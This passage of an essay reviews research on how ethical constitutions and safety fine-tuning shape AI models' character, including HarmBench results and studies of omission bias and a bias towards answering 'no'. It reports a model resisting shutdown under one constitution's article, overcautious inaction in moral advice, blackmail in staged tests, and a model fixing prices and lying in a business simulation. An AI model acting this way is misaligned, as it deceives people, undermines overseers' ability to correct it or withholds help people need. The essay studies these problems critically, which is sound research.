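Revision can also remove useful advice. After one round, the deontological answer still advised anyone with a legitimate concern to raise it through the proper channels. The final version omits this advice and urges the user to let go of any thoughts of retaliation. The virtuous and subordinate answers kept the advice. This is only one example, but it is a small case of norm loss, because the deontological answer still refused the request but no longer helped someone with a real grievance.

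The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safety answers. For the "broad" models, the safety examples covered all the usual categories of harm. For the "narrow" models, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved chemical or biological harm, and checked that no illegal-acts example involved misinformation, so each narrow model had one category of harm that was clearly absent from its safety examples.

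### Less harm in unseen categories

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests for testing whether a model complies. Del Pinal and colleagues used 240 of them, collected five answers to each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The table shows the percentage judged harmful. The last two columns cover only the category that the training examples left out.

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Illegal acts only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
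|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| No safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

Good conduct clearly spread from one kind of request to others. Even in the worst narrow model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 92.1% to 35.8%, and learning to refuse help with harassment more than halved compliance with chemical and biological requests. Del Pinal and colleagues call this *emergent alignment*. It was far from complete, since the models trained narrowly to refuse help with harassment still gave harmful answers to between about a third and nearly half of the chemical and biological requests.

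The ranking of the constitutions also changed with the training data. On chemical and biological requests, the consequentialist model was the worst of the four after broad training, at 13.8%, but the best when the models were trained only on harassment. On misinformation, it was about as good as the virtuous and deontological models after broad training, but worse than both when the training covered only illegal acts. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking based on familiar harms will hold for unfamiliar ones.

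The evidence doesn't show which constitution carries over best to unseen categories. It covers only two pairs of training and unseen categories, and the consequentialist model had opposite results on them. The significance tests also treat five answers to the same request as independent, although such answers tend to be alike, so small gaps, such as 18.5% against 22.0%, are less certain than the tests suggest.

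The experiment also doesn't show that a model needs a constitution for good conduct to spread. All the safety training used one of the four constitutions, so there was no comparison with training on plain refusals that gave no ethical reasons, which might have worked just as well. HarmBench doesn't penalise refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The ordinary helpful examples in the training data probably prevented such blanket refusal, but this can't be confirmed from the safety results.

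### Whether each model adopted its own ethics

To find out whether the training had instilled a particular character or just a general tendency to be good, the researchers gave the models 360 statements and asked whether they would say each one. The table shows how often a model's response matched the ethical view named in the first column, in percent. (The researchers reversed about half the statements, so matching sometimes meant disagreeing.)

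| View and model | Before | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian view, consequentialist model | 61 | 82 | 84 | 75 |
| Duty-based view, consequentialist model | 63 | 13 | 32 | 56 |
| Duty-based view, deontological model | 63 | 63 | 96 | 94 |
| Utilitarian view, deontological model | 61 | 16 | 35 | 60 |
| Virtue-ethical view, virtuous model | 93 | 90 | 95 | 91 |
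| Deference to authority, subordinate model | 57 | 33 | 68 | 63 |

The consequentialist and deontological models diverged, as expected if fine-tuning gave each a distinct character. A general tendency to be good would not make one model reject duties and another reject utilitarianism. The virtuous model's result is uninformative because the original model already agreed with nearly all the virtue statements.

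This is weaker evidence of character than it looks, because the training answers stated their ethical theories openly. The deontological answer about the co-worker, for example, includes the sentence "The rightness of our actions does not depend on whether they produce beneficial outcomes". A model trained on hundreds of such answers could agree with a similar statement in a questionnaire by repeating what it had learned to say. Baines and colleagues' shipping clerks showed that a model can endorse rules it doesn't follow, so questionnaire answers need to be checked against the model's decisions.

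The broad subordinate model rarely disagreed with anything, but going by the reported rates of agreement and disagreement, it gave no clear position on 58% to 73% of the statements, depending on the view. The original model was unclear on at most 11%. Someone who asked such a model for a straight answer would often not get one, and HarmBench would not detect this flaw.

### Choosing an ideal the prior already contains

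Del Pinal and colleagues use the word *projectability* for how well a character carries over to situations unlike its training examples. They argue that even an excellent ethical theory could project badly if the pretraining text contains no coherent character who lives by it, because the model would have little to guide it in situations the examples don't cover. A developer should therefore prefer an ideal that the pretraining text already represents well, or add text that represents it.

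The argument is plausible, but this experiment only partly supports it. The researchers did not measure how well pretraining had represented each ideal. If the original model's agreement with each ideal is a rough guide, virtue ethics was the most familiar by a wide margin, and the virtuous character should have projected best. It did on misinformation after training on illegal acts, but it tied for last with the subordinate character on chemical and biological requests after harassment training. High agreement may also just mean that few texts argue against courage and honesty, not that the pretraining data contains many well-drawn characters with those virtues.

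Developers could also choose whichever constitution does best in each category and train on the combined examples, using the virtuous examples for cybercrime, for instance, and the deontological ones for misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues warn that this could create an "ethical Frankenstein" whose conduct in a new category would be hard to predict. Preference training with many human raters may already have a similar result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the same worry about ordinary assistants, because later training may assemble their character from fragments of many speakers and give them values that nobody intended.

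### Claude's constitution

Anthropic faces this problem with its Claude models because some of the traits it wants are rare in human writing. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being switched off or modified, real uncertainty about one's own nature, and the ability to work with many copies of oneself. They describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character, which later training draws out. The constitution is thus meant to help form the character as well as set a standard for it.

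Most of the published evidence on outcomes comes from Anthropic's own tests. In these, training on Kutasov and colleagues' stories and constitution documents made blackmail much rarer, and training on carefully reasoned answers reduced it further. If training works by providing evidence about a character, reasons should help, because a refusal without them is consistent with many motives. But the tests were mostly staged scenarios, and they measured misconduct more closely than everyday norms such as keeping promises.

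The model can also act out of character when an instruction conflicts with that character. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The example shows that a description of good character doesn't guarantee honest dealing, though it doesn't show whether Claude would have behaved worse without the constitution.

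It is also unclear whether all of a model's conduct comes from the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a mathematics task and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text it was not supposed to be writing. The researchers do not think this settles the matter, but the result is a reason to test more than the Assistant's replies.

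### A bias towards doing nothing

Under one article of the deontological constitution, causing harm is worse than allowing it. Many philosophers defend that distinction, but psychologists call judging harm from inaction too leniently *omission bias*. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that ordinary assistants have a stronger omission bias than people do, although none of the models had that constitution.

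*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They were also more altruistic than people in nine other problems that set self-interest against the common good.

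Further experiments showed a second bias, towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" both to "Should they leave the call to help?" and to "Should they stay on the call instead of helping?"

Researchers can separate the biases by asking both questions. Suppose a model answers "no" to leaving 80% of the time and "no" to staying 60% of the time. It has chosen inaction in 80% of its answers about leaving and 40% of its answers about staying, or 60% overall, which is a mild preference for inaction. It has also said "no" 70% of the time, whereas a consistent adviser would say "no" 50% of the time across the two questions, whatever it preferred. The participants in Cheung and colleagues' studies did not show this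 bias towards "no".

The claim that assistant training causes both biases rests on a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had caused them.

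That conclusion is reasonable for Llama 3.1 but too strong for assistants in general. The comparison covers one model family and doesn't identify which part of chatbot training was responsible. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show no bias, so the pretrained model's result needs support from a test of how well it understood the dilemmas. *OMIT the Action* (2026) adds that the study used few dilemmas, had no clear procedure for choosing them from earlier research on people, and tested no remedy.

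Assistants also differ widely. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether, in the trolley problem, to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, 99.2% of the time. Training an assistant therefore needn't produce a preference for inaction. But a single question can't distinguish a preference for acting from a preference for saying "yes". All these models also date from 2024 or earlier.

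### When good training teaches a vice

Under the persona selection hypothesis, safety training could cause omission bias because its examples mostly show the good character declining to do something. If few examples show the character helping at some sacrifice or risk, the model may learn that good people avoid getting involved. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the training displaces the common norm that a decent person should help a roommate in distress or report a serious danger.

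Some caution is desirable in an agent that acts by itself. A model that reported a user to the police after misreading a spreadsheet could do serious harm, so its developer may rightly want a higher bar for action than a person would apply. This argument is weaker for advice, because a person who knows the situation makes the final decision. It doesn't excuse the bias towards answering "no" at all, because rewording a question doesn't change the risk.

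Safety training can also teach dishonesty. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. They predict that training the model to say falsely that it has no such instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The developer could keep the instructions just as confidential by training the model to say truthfully that it can't share them.

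The ideal can contain a trait the developer doesn't want. The virtuous constitution produced the safest broad model on HarmBench, but one of its articles tells the AI to refuse its own shutdown when the shutdown is meant as a humiliation. Self-respect is a virtue in people, but it could lead a model to resist correction. HarmBench has no requests that would reveal this.

Del Pinal and colleagues' models would be well suited to testing where omission bias comes from. Researchers could give all twelve models the same dilemmas in both wordings. If only the deontological models favoured inaction, the constitution would be the likely cause. If the consequentialist models also did, despite a constitution that judges actions by their results, the refusals that all twelve had trained on would be the more likely cause.
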